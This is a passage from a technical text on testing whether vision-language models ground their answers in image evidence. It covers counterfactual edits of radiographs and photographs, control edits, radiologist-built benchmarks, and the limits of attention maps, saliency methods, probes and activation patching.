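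For the effusion assistant, the evaluator usually knows only that the answer should change from "yes" to "no" once the signs of fluid are removed. This is enough to catch an assistant that always answers "yes". It would not catch one that gets every case backwards, because swapping "yes" and "no" commutes with itself, but ordinary accuracy testing would quickly expose that error. The theory does not cover an assistant that relies on chest drains, because its error depends on something in the image other than the right answer. The edit can still expose this assistant, provided that removing the fluid leaves the drain exactly as it was.

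## Altering the visual evidence in photographs and scans

In a counterfactual evidence test, an evaluator alters or removes the visual evidence for an answer, such as the signs of fluid in a radiograph, leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and checks the model's response. For photographs and scans, this is the most direct test of whether the model depends on that evidence, provided that the edit does what the evaluator intended.

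### Evidence edits and control edits

The evaluator first has to find the evidence, which software can do for photographs. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes the main noun from the question ("spoon" from "Is there a spoon in the image?"), draws a box around the object with a detector and traces its outline with a segmentation model. The pipeline then widens the outline by four pixels so that the edit doesn't leave a sharp edge. For scans, evaluators usually rely on outlines or boxes drawn by experts.

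The evaluator then edits that region and, as a control, makes the same kind of edit to an equally large region elsewhere. Without the control, a changed answer is ambiguous, because any black box or smudge might have changed it. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked, and compared this with blacking out boxes of the same size in the corner of the image and at an anatomically matched position. The matched position is a fairer comparison, because the corner of a radiograph usually contains little of interest.

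Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, turn the comparison into a number, the evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = P(finding denied | evidence erased) − P(finding denied | control edit)

A model "denies" a finding if it answers that the finding is absent or declines to decide. The gap is 1 for a perfect reader and, like the difference between "yes" rates, 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. It is also 0 for a model that answers "no" whenever an image looks edited, which is the main reason for the control.

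An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can detect smaller effects. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) measures how much masking the evidence reduces the model's margin in favour of its answer, then subtracts the reduction caused by a control mask.

Average effects can hide a lot of variation between questions. In *Evidence-RL* (2026), disturbing the evidence region had, on average, about four times as much effect as disturbing other regions, both for counting questions and for questions about whether something was present. But the evidence region had the larger effect on only 63.4% of individual counting questions and 55.0% of presence questions, so a minority of questions with large effects probably account for much of the average. With blank images, where no region contains evidence, these shares fell to 40.4% and 44.8%.

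### When an unchanged answer is legitimate

Hiding the evidence is not the same as removing it, and the two call for different answers. For a radiograph with fluid at the base of one lung, the right answers to "Is there a pleural effusion?" would be:

| Edit | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Cover the fluid with a grey box | "Can't tell", unless signs elsewhere settle it |
| Replace the fluid with healthy-looking anatomy | "No" |
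| Make the same edit where there is no fluid | "Yes" |
| Keep the region with the fluid and cover everything else | "Yes", if that region is enough to recognise an effusion |

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* defines terms for deciding such cases. Evidence is **necessary** if altering it alone leaves the original answer unsupported. The remaining evidence is **sufficient** if it still supports the answer after the edit. If several cues are each sufficient, the evidence is **redundant**, and removing one of them need not change the answer. These definitions concern what the edited scene supports, not how the model computes its answer.

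Suppose a patient has fluid on both sides of the chest, and an editor erases the fluid on the left from the image. The right answer to "Is there a pleural effusion?" is still "yes", but the right answer to "Is there a left pleural effusion?" changes to "no". A more specific question can therefore make the same evidence necessary for the original answer.

Editing one sign at a time can also miss a real dependence. An assistant might answer "yes" if it detects either a blunted costophrenic angle or a haze over the lung base. When a scan shows both, restoring the angle alone or clearing the haze alone won't change the answer, so the assistant would seem to rely on neither. The evaluator should therefore also remove all the signs together, and require a "no" only when nothing left in the image supports a "yes".

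### Editing the evidence that a model cites

Evaluators don't have to choose the evidence themselves. Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT) uses the model's own explanation to decide what to edit:

1. The evaluator asks the VLM a question about an image and then, in the same conversation, asks for the reason for its answer.
2. A language model extracts up to two visual concepts from the explanation, such as a red traffic light, and writes an editing instruction for each.
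3. An image editor carries out the instructions, making the second edit on top of the first.
4. Software checks that each edit is local. It outlines the target, aligns the two images and counts the pixels that changed. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. A failed edit gets one retry, which rescues about a fifth of the failures, and the evaluator discards the rest.
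5. The VLM answers the original question about the edited image and explains its new answer. A language model then judges both.

The judge gives the answer a 1 if it fits the edited scene and a 0 if not, and gives the explanation a 1 if the evidence it cites is still valid. The score for each edit is the product of the two, so it is 1 only if both are right, and the overall score is the average across edits. A second scoring method rates the response as a whole from 1 to 5 and rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

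In one example, a VLM said a sport was rugby because the ball was oval. The editor replaced the ball on the tee with a round football. The VLM still answered "rugby" and cited an oval ball, so it scored 0. Something else in the scene might have justified the answer, but the explanation was wrong.

The researchers built a benchmark of 300 image-question pairs. Of these, 160 combine everyday photographs with questions that require general knowledge, 80 are about driving scenes and 60 are about the positions of objects. They tested six models, none of which is a current frontier model. The answer and explanation scores below are from tests with one edit.

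| Model | Answer | Explanation | Overall binary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The models' answers matched the edited scene more often than their explanations did, so the models sometimes gave an appropriate answer while citing evidence that was no longer in the image. Every model did worst on the spatial questions, with binary scores of 0.22 to 0.43.

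The researchers also tested Gemini-2.5-Flash with different image editors and judges. Changing the editor moved the binary score by only about a point, from 0.61 to 0.60 with Qwen3-235B as the judge and from 0.53 to 0.54 with GPT-5.2. It had a larger effect on the 1-to-5 ratings, where Qwen3-235B's scores differed by 5 points. Changing the judge from Qwen3-235B to GPT-5.2 lowered the binary score by 6 to 8 points. The judge also chose which concepts to edit, so GPT-5.2 may have been stricter or chosen harder edits. Across five runs with the same editor and judge, the binary score averaged 0.578, with a standard deviation of 0.036, so Gemini-2.5-Flash's three-point lead over GLM-4.6V-106B is too small to mean much.

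The judge's prompt contains the editing instructions but not the edited image, so its scoring assumes that the editor followed them. The pixel check can show that something changed in the right place, but not that it changed as instructed. Two people examined 128 of the edits, and their verdicts on whether each edit was valid matched the automatic check in 90% and 95% of cases. On the 88 edits where they also agreed with each other about the model's score, the judge's score matched theirs 83 times. These results are reassuring for everyday photographs, but a rule that lets nearly 30% of the background change would be far too loose for a radiograph, where the editor could alter a drain or a whole lung within that allowance.

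The researchers treat a failure as behavioural evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, while a pass indicates "only that no inconsistency was detected under the tested interventions". A pass doesn't prove that the explanation describes the process that produced the answer.

### Answers that outlast the evidence

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on seven open models. Most of their questions came from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The models scored 94–98% with the photographs and 50–57% without them, where chance is about 50%, so they depended on the images.

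The researchers then selected questions about objects that were present and hid those objects. The share of "yes" answers fell from 93–99% to 67–94% when they blacked out the object's exact shape, and to 44–84% when they blacked out a box around it. These answers are hard to grade because a black shape in the outline of a giraffe is still recognisable as a giraffe, and a fork probably does lie beneath a black box next to a plate.

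The third edit is more informative. An image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, so that "no" became the right answer. Six models still answered "yes" to 27–63% of the questions. The main text describes no check for other examples of the object left in these images, but such cases would have to be common to explain a rate of 63%.

There was no control edit of equal size, which makes the drops in the "yes" rate harder to attribute to the object itself. The missing control matters little for answers that stayed "yes", because there was no change to explain.

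Lan and colleagues also measured a decision margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Every edit to the object reduced this margin, even when the answer didn't change. But after the replacement, the margin still favoured "yes" more than it did with no image. Something else in the scene evidently supported the answer, so a model can depend strongly on the image but only weakly on the evidence.

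*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) sharpens this conflict by changing how many of a given feature an animal or object has. The dataset has 554 image pairs, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears. An image generator produced both images in each pair, and people checked every pair and had the generator redo any with an unclear count. The question was multiple-choice, with four options.

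Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones. The majority vote of 25 people scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though voting removes most individual slips. The models gave the usual number, such as two ears for a rabbit, in 39.1% of their answers to edited images, and some other wrong number in 11.4%. If they were simply bad at counting, their mistakes should have been less concentrated on the usual number.

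The size of the drop varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% on edited ones, below the open model Gemma-4-31B (64.6%). Most of these tests had reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four models raised their accuracy on edited images by an average of 3.8 points. A warning that some images were altered raised accuracy on edited images by 4.3 points across all sixteen models.

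Models did much worse with removals than with additions, giving the usual number for 64–67% of the images with something missing and 22–36% of those with something extra. If this pattern carries over to radiology, an assistant may respond well to added fluid and poorly to its removal, so an evaluator needs to test both edits.

Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the subject's name in the question, for example changing "parrot" to "animal", with almost no effect. The question no longer named the parrot, so the model must have arrived at the usual number by recognising the parrot in the picture. Tests that remove the whole image would miss this kind of prior, because it depends on the image.

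A model might overlook an edit because the detail is small. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* by giving models crops, enlargements and outlines of the edited region. Without this help, and with prompts that deliberately reminded it of what was normal, GPT-5 was 78.3% accurate on original images and 46.7% accurate on edited ones. Crops and enlargements improved the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They had little effect or a negative effect overall on several open models, so finding the right region wasn't the main difficulty for those models.

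A model can also change its answer and make a new mistake. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) tests for this by keeping the evidence the same, changing the question, and checking whether the evidence now favors the answer it supports. In one image, a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A close-up of the red umbrella should not affect the answer about the boy's umbrella, but it should raise the probability of "red" when the question is about the woman's. The test requires access to the model's probabilities for each possible answer.

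### Tests built with radiologists

People with the right training have to decide what counts as evidence in medical images. For *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists built 300 cases, including the correct answers and a box around the relevant region. A fourth radiologist, who had not helped build the cases, took the test for comparison.

Two versions of each suitable image test whether a model uses the visual evidence. The first greys out everything except the relevant region, so the original answer is still correct. The second greys out the relevant region, so the correct choice becomes an option stating that the visual evidence is insufficient. A model that chose this option whenever it detected a grey area would fail the first version, so each version acts as a check on the other.

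Jiang and colleagues subtract accuracy on the masked version from accuracy on the region-only version. The difference was +49.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, +22.9 for Claude Opus 4.7, −27.1 for GPT-5.4-nano and only +4.5 for the radiologist. A perfect reader would score 100% on both versions, for a difference of zero, while a model that reads the region perfectly but never reports missing evidence would have a difference of 100. A large positive difference therefore shows that a model is sensitive to the region, but not that it behaves safely when the region is hidden.

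The researchers recognise this and add masked accuracy back in when they calculate a grounding score. If a is region-only accuracy and m is masked accuracy, the score is

½[(a − m + 50) + m] = ½(a + 50)

as long as the difference a − m is between −50 and +50, which it was for every model they tested. Masked accuracy cancels out. The grounding score therefore doesn't reward a model for recognising that the evidence is missing, and an evaluator should look at the two accuracies separately. (The overall MedVIGIL score, on which the radiologist got 83.3 and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69.2, includes this grounding score.)

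Gurram and colleagues removed the evidence completely from 219 medical images in which experts had outlined a lesion, including polyps, brain tumours and findings on chest X-rays. A program erased each lesion by inpainting, which fills a region to match its surroundings, and made a control edit of the same shape elsewhere. Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 83–89% of the questions correctly when the lesion was intact. They still reported the lesion in 41–62% of cases after it was erased, and their evidence sensitivity gaps were between 0.27 and 0.47.

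A language prior alone can't explain these reports. When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with plain grey ones, none of the nine models reported a finding. Something in the erased images prompted the reports, possibly the surrounding tissue, an instrument or part of the lesion.

### How an edit can fail

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the images from which the finding had been erased, without being told which images were edited, and still considered the finding present in 16. The nine models reported the finding 64.6% of the time on those 16 images and 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%) on the 20 that the specialists accepted as successfully erased. Without this check, an evaluator would have put the rate at about 53% for all 36 images.

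So faulty edits inflated the result but didn't account for most of it. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier round, two trainee doctors both saw no finding in 10 of the erased images, and the models reported one on those images in 26% of cases (10% to 42%). Readers also make mistakes. The radiologist reported a finding on 5 of 29 unedited images labelled as free of lesions. Including such images in the reading session lets the evaluator estimate how many rejected edits actually succeeded.

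The label can also be wrong even when an edit removes only what it should. About half of the lesion questions in the study by Gurram and colleagues were general, such as "Is there an abnormality?", and the correct answer to these is still "yes" if the patient has another abnormality. The models reported 52.4% of erased polyps when the question was general and 26.9% when it was specifically about polyps. The two kinds of question were used with different images, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but specific questions make better tests.

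Traces of editing can cause the opposite problem by making a model appear to use the evidence. Gurram and colleagues found that a classifier could distinguish control-edited images from unedited ones with an AUROC of 0.826. They then trained small VLMs on edited images. One trained only on erasures reported 43.2% of intact lesions as absent after another part of the image was edited with a tool not used in training. Adding control edits to the training data reduced this to 16.0%.

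They also varied how much of the lesion they removed. An early version of their main model denied 4.2% of lesions after an edit elsewhere in the image, 7.0% when they erased the lesion and pasted it back, 19.6% when they erased half of it, and 86.7% when they erased all of it. A model that responded only to traces of editing would have denied most of the lesions pasted back.

Even so, doing well on edited images didn't mean doing well on unedited ones. The main model, MedScope-4B, had an evidence sensitivity gap of 0.76 on the edited test images, compared with 0.34 for the model it was based on. But both models had a gap of 0.24 on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, where each pair had one frame with a polyp and one without. In another test, MedScope-4B answered "absent" for all 100 patients with pneumothorax. Adding unedited images to the training raised the gap from 0.42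 to 0.61 on video from a hospital that was new to the models.

A model that fails on unnatural images may also still respond correctly to the changes it meets in practice. One edited picture shows a rabbit with four ears. Sun and colleagues replaced brain tumours in one type of MRI scan with the same tumours from another type, which creates an image that no scanner would produce. The high human scores in *CounterCount* show that people could read the edited pictures, but they do not show that the pictures were typical.

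The editor should remove some of the cues that usually accompany the evidence and keep others. A large effusion can push the heart to one side. If the editor erases the fluid but leaves the heart displaced, a radiologist could still reasonably suspect an effusion, so the label "no" is doubtful. A chest drain should stay, because it doesn't show whether there is fluid now.

### Testing the effusion assistant

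An evaluator can now separate an assistant that reads the fluid from one that reads the drain. Starting with a radiograph that shows both, they make three edited versions:

| Version | Right answer | Assistant that relies on fluid | Assistant that relies on drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and drain (original) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drain only | No | No | Yes |
| Fluid only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No | No |

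Only the two middle rows distinguish the assistants. The evaluator also needs a control version, made by using the same tool at the base of the other lung, where there is no fluid. The answer for the control should stay "yes".

Editing tools may be good enough to change one finding in a scan and leave the rest intact. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, trained an image generator on pairs of radiographs taken of the same patient at different times, with no newly documented change in other findings or devices. An edit counted as valid if it made the requested change, altered nothing else important and left no serious artefacts. By this standard, 180 of 190 removals of a pleural effusion were valid, as were 208 of 212 insertions. Two readers who didn't know which method had produced each image reviewed 240 edits covering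 six findings and judged 93.3% of this editor's results valid.

These results look much better than the 20 of 36 erasures that specialists accepted in the other study, but the assessments differed. The readers judged whether the editor had carried out a particular request, whereas the specialists only had to decide whether a finding was present. Knowing what an edit was supposed to do could make a reader more lenient.

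To protect the rest of the image, the editor copies the original pixels back everywhere outside a mask. Inside the mask it can still alter things it shouldn't, including the drain, which often runs through the fluid that the editor has to remove. A radiologist therefore has to confirm that the "drain only" version no longer shows signs of fluid and that the drain still looks the same. The radiologist should judge whether there are signs of fluid without knowing which images are edited, and should be able to answer "can't tell".

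Without this check, a good assistant could also fail the test. The example certificate at the start required a correct change of answer in at least 95% of cases. If all ten of the invalid removals had left fluid visible, a perfect reader would have kept answering "yes" in those cases and scored 94.7%. The evaluator should exclude edits that the radiologist rejects and report how many there were.

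Gurram and colleagues excluded 623 diffuse chest X-ray findings because an editor can't erase them locally, which limits the claim. Fluid that spreads into a haze when a patient lies flat poses the same difficulty, so a test on upright patients with clearly visible fluid would provide little evidence about patients in intensive care.

Finally, the evaluator can look for real pairs of radiographs, taken before and after a hospital drains an effusion. Sometimes the fluid has gone while the tube is still in place, so the second film provides the "drain only" version without any editing. The comparison is less controlled, because the patient's posture and other conditions may have changed between the two films. But MedScope-4B's results on colonoscopy video show why an evaluator needs both edited and real pairs. An assistant could change its answer correctly on edited radiographs and still fail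 to recognise that a real patient's effusion has gone.

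## Attention maps, attribution and internal probes

Evidence edits require an image editor, a radiologist and a large set of scans. Heatmaps seem easier for an evaluator with white-box access. As the effusion assistant answers, it computes numbers that connect its output to each part of the radiograph, and software can turn those numbers into a heatmap. But a heatmap that is hottest over a blunted costophrenic angle doesn't show that the assistant relied on the fluid, because an assistant that answers "yes" to everything could produce the same heatmap.

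### How a heatmap is made

The language model in a VLM passes its tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from itself and the tokens before it, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each one. If sᵢⱼ is a score for how well token j matches what token i is looking for, the weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

so the weights for token i add up to 1. Token i then receives the sum of aᵢⱼcⱼ over all j, where cⱼ is a vector that represents the content of token j.

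Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, so anyone who makes a heatmap has to choose which weights to display. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, took MedGemma-4B's weights from the last text token to each of the 256 visual tokens, averaged them over all heads in layers 10 to 20, and laid out the averages on the visual tokens' 16 × 16 grid. Other layers, heads or starting tokens could have given a different map for the same answer.

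A high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the answer, because the content vector it multiplies may contribute little. According to *AnswerMap* (2026), much of a VLM's attention goes to "sink" tokens, which are irrelevant to the question.

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the image. Let m be the assistant's decision margin in favour of "yes". The gradient ∂m/∂xⱼ is the rate at which m changes when patch j changes very slightly. Grad-CAM applies this idea to a network's internal feature maps, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Some methods multiply the gradient by the attention weight. All of them require white-box access. The plain gradient describes only tiny changes. When the assistant has detected plenty of fluid, slightly less of it may not change m, so the gradient can be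 close to zero even where removing all the fluid would reverse the answer.

Occlusion hides patch j, runs the model again and records the change in the margin:

δⱼ = m(x) − m(x with patch j hidden)

Hiding image patches one at a time measures a real effect on the output and requires only the answer probabilities. It is slow because it needs one run per patch, and it has the same weakness as other edits that remove one piece of evidence at a time. Hiding one patch of a large effusion may not change the output, because the neighbouring patches still show fluid.

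### Whether attention explains an answer

Researchers disagreed about whether attention explains a model's predictions before VLMs became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights in models that classified text or answered questions about it agreed only weakly with gradient measures of each word's importance. They could also often replace a model's attention weights with a very different set and get nearly the same prediction. If two different attention maps fit the same answer equally well, it is hard to call either one the reason for it.

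Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each input while leaving the rest of the model fixed, and that training might never produce such weights. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. A simpler model guided by the new attention weights performed worse than one guided by the originals. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one worthless.

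Much of this dispute is about what counts as an explanation. The narrower question for certification is whether the highlighted region affected the answer, and neither paper gives a general reason to assume that it did.

Heatmaps can also fail to reflect what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change completely. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this check, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before, which resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Some methods also failed a second check, which used models trained on shuffled labels.

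A radiograph contains many edges, such as the ribs, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A map that traced them could look reasonable to a doctor even if it didn't depend on the model. Passing the checks shows only that the map depends on what the model learned, not that it marks what caused an answer.

### Heatmaps against radiologists' annotations

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared heatmaps for chest X-rays with radiologists' annotations and with the effects of occlusion. They tested MedGemma-4B, its two consistency-trained versions, LLaVA-Rad, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B and the chest X-ray model CheXagent. As positive controls, they used Grad-CAM maps from two conventional image classifiers trained on chest X-rays.

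They began with 637 PadChest images on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. They kept the tenth of each attention map with the highest values and measured how much of the box it covered. For comparison, they did the same with boxes they had shifted, moved far away or given a random size. Without these control boxes, a map that was always strongest in the middle of the chest might seem to locate many abnormalities.

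For the original MedGemma-4B, the true boxes had the lowest coverage, at 3.7%, compared with 4.2% for shifted boxes, 4.8% for boxes of random size and 5.2% for distant boxes. If coverage means the share of the box that lies in the top tenth of the map, a random map would score about 10%. Attention probably collected in places that neither the true boxes nor the control boxes usually covered, such as sink tokens.

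The next comparison used 643 samples from CheXlocalize, a dataset in which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. No method placed more than 22% of a VLM's map inside the outline. The hottest point fell inside the outline in 7.2% of attention maps from the original MedGemma-4B, 42.9% of those from the version with all layers fine-tuned, and none of those from Qwen3-VL.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the VLMs failed this test and the classifiers passed, but their figures are less clear-cut. The fully fine-tuned MedGemma placed 21.4% of its attention inside the outlines, compared with about 15% in a shuffled comparison, so its map carried some information about the finding. One of the classifiers did no better, with 20.9% of its map inside the outline. The hottest point of that classifier's map fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, which was 12.5 points above the shuffled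 comparison. A gradient-weighted map for one version of MedGemma was 17.1 points above it. Since both MedGemma and the classifier left about four fifths of their maps outside the outline, that share can't distinguish a bad map from a good one.

### Comparing attention with occlusion

An attention map could miss the radiologist's box and still be accurate if the model relied on something else, such as a chest drain. To check for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan hid each patch of the PadChest images in turn and measured the change in the margin. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the patches' attention weights, which is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

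| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-Rad has the only positive correlation between attention and effect in the table, but removing the image hardly ever changed its answers. Hiding a patch also barely affected it, so the correlation describes a pattern among very small effects. Taken alone, the correlation would make LLaVA-Rad look like the best model in the table, so such correlations are worth interpreting only after another test has established that the model uses the image.

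The negative correlations are small. Even at −0.168, attention is almost useless for predicting which patches are important. On 300 images from another dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Attention therefore fails to identify the important patches on both datasets, but the finding that it tends to be lower on those patches doesn't generalise.

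More elaborate methods did no better on PadChest. Integrated gradients and gradient-weighted attention both correlated negatively (between −0.19 and −0.28) with the size of the occlusion effect for every MedGemma version. RISE, which hides many random parts of the image at once, gave almost uniform maps and a correlation of about 0.01.

This part of the study lacks a positive control, because it reports no such correlations for the classifiers. The nearest substitute is a test that restores an image's pixels in the order the map ranks them. One classifier scored 0.690 with its own map and 0.666 with a random order. The 0.024 gap was statistically significant, but no larger in absolute value than the largest gap among the VLMs. So it is unclear how high the correlation would be for a map known to be faithful. Each patch covers only 1/256 of the image, so for a large finding, the effect of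 hiding one patch may be mostly noise. MedGemma's occlusion maps can't be pure noise, though, since they put noticeably more weight inside the radiologists' boxes than attention did.

CheXagent doesn't expose the attention weights that these maps need, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the whole box and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset, hiding the box lowered the margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random region, and by 0.692 more when they blurred the regions instead of greying them out. On PadChest, a Spanish dataset, the difference was 0.038, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.100. They attribute this to the model being grounded only where the annotations match the style it knows. Whatever the reason, a certificate based on VinDr-CXR would not have held for PadChest.

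### When attention does find the evidence

*PSF-Med* found a more encouraging pattern in 200 PadChest images. MedGemma-4B's attention covered an average of 14.2% of the annotated region when its answer stayed the same after the question was reworded, and 8.4% when the answer flipped. The paper suggests that answers flip partly because the model isn't attending to the relevant evidence.

That is possible, but the analysis had no control boxes. An enlarged heart takes up much more of a radiograph than a nodule does, so it would receive more attention by chance, and questions about it may be easier to answer consistently. The paper defines coverage in two ways, as the share of attention inside the box and as the share of the box with high attention. *Attention Without Grounding* used the same model, dataset and layers and found average coverage of 3.7%, lower than in either group here, so the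 two studies must differ in their samples or in how they measured coverage.

Mann and colleagues studied three small open models, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, and found almost no correlation between how focused a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for how widely attention was spread and 0.001 for the number of separate hot spots. PaliGemma, for example, focused sharply on a dog but wrongly answered that it wasn't wearing a collar. LLaVA-1.5's attention was often scattered when the model correctly answered questions about a whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

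Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues don't report results for masking a random 30%, which would presumably also lower accuracy to some extent.

Attention may be more informative when only certain layers are used. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured how well each layer's attention separated image patches containing the evidence from other patches. Averaging over all layers gave an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.76 across six models. Using only the best tenth of the layers and removing isolated spikes raised it to between 0.79 and 0.85. They then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the question again. Accuracy rose by 4.6 to 6.5 points for four Qwen and Gemma models. It also rose for LLaVA and InternVL models, but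 the heatmaps used for them came from a Qwen model, so those gains are not evidence about LLaVA's or InternVL's own attention.

An evaluator can't simply adopt these maps, for two reasons. First, choosing the layers took about 100 images with annotated evidence. These were documents and scenes containing text, where the answer is usually printed in one place and is easier to mark off than fluid at the base of a lung. Second, a well-placed heatmap doesn't show that the model used what it attended to. Liu and colleagues found that the deeper layers attended to the evidence even when the model answered wrongly. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes similar cases, in which attention covered the right region but the model's text gave it the wrong attribute.

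*AnswerMap* put several kinds of map through the same deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B. For each question that the model had answered correctly, the researchers greyed out the top eighth of the map and asked again. These are the percentages of answers that changed:

| Map | Questions about text in photographs | Questions about objects and relations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
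| Gradient-based relevancy | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Random region | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Attention maps did better than a random region on text but not on objects. Occlusion did much better on both, as expected, because it scores each region by the effect of hiding it.

The paper's own method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one strip at a time and asks whether the target is there. Each square's score is the "yes" probability for its row multiplied by that for its column. A map takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for occlusion, and needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the researchers could run it on GPT-6 Sol through its public interface. The method measures whether a strip is enough for the model to recognise the target, while occlusion measures whether a patch is necessary. This is a drawback in radiology,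 where a finding may be hard to recognise in a narrow strip. Two findings in different rows and columns would also produce false hot spots at the other two squares where those rows and columns cross.

### Probes that predict correct answers

Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Mann and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer about an object in a photograph was correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. A larger network that received LLaVA-1.5's attention maps from all 32 layers reached 0.725. If a hospital wanted to flag doubtful answers, a probe would be a much better tool than a heatmap.

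However, a probe can predict whether a model's answer is correct even when the model doesn't rely on the image. Suppose the effusion assistant's hidden states clearly encode whether fluid is present, but a fault in its last layer makes it answer "yes" every time. Its answer is then correct exactly when fluid is present, so a probe that detects fluid from the hidden states would predict correctness perfectly, even though the assistant's answers don't depend on the image.

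A probe can also do well without any visual information. If the assistant is usually right about effusions and usually wrong about some rarer finding, a probe can predict whether the answer is correct from the wording of the question alone. A probe's accuracy shows what information the hidden states contain, but not whether the model uses it.

Researchers can investigate whether a model uses the information a probe detects by switching off the units that the probe relies on. Mann and colleagues found that switching off five such units in LLaVA-1.5 lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, or four questions out of 200, while switching off five random units had no effect. In Qwen2-VL, switching off ten such units made no difference on 100 questions. The information may exist in many places, or the model may not need it. These tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, and Mann and colleagues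 describe their probes as correlational.

To train a probe for grounding, an evaluator would need examples where the answer is known to depend on the evidence and examples where it is known not to. Those labels would have to come from evidence edits, so the probe might reduce the work of later testing but could not replace the edits.

In a related approach that doesn't use the VLM's internals, Miah and colleagues used a separate image encoder to score how well an image fits a question. Used alone, this score reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%. It would be a useful safeguard in a hospital where uploads sometimes fail. But the score is the same whichever VLM answers the question, so it can't show whether the VLM used the image.

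### Patching one feature in MedGemma

Changing a model's internal state and observing the answer gives stronger evidence than only reading the state. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first. *PSF-Med* used a variant of this method to find out why MedGemma-4B changes its answers when a question is reworded.

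The internal state at a layer is a list of thousands of numbers that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses this list as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something recognisable. The autoencoder for layer 17 had 16,384 features, with about 77 active per token.

The researchers collected 158 cases in which rewording a question had reversed the model's answer, and looked for features that changed along with it. Feature 3818 stood out, with its activation rising by 268 when one question about pleural effusion was reworded. Further tests suggested that it responds to formal language. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" but 23 for "Big heart?", and low for casual questions even when they contained the word "evidence". When the feature was active, the model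 was more likely to answer "no".

To test whether the feature helped cause the flips, they removed its change from the model's state:

h_patched = h_reworded − (f_reworded − f_original) × w

Here h is the state at the last token, f is the activation of the feature, and w is the direction in which the feature moves the state. On average, this undid 44.8% of the change in the margin, and fully reversed the flip in 23 of the 158 cases.

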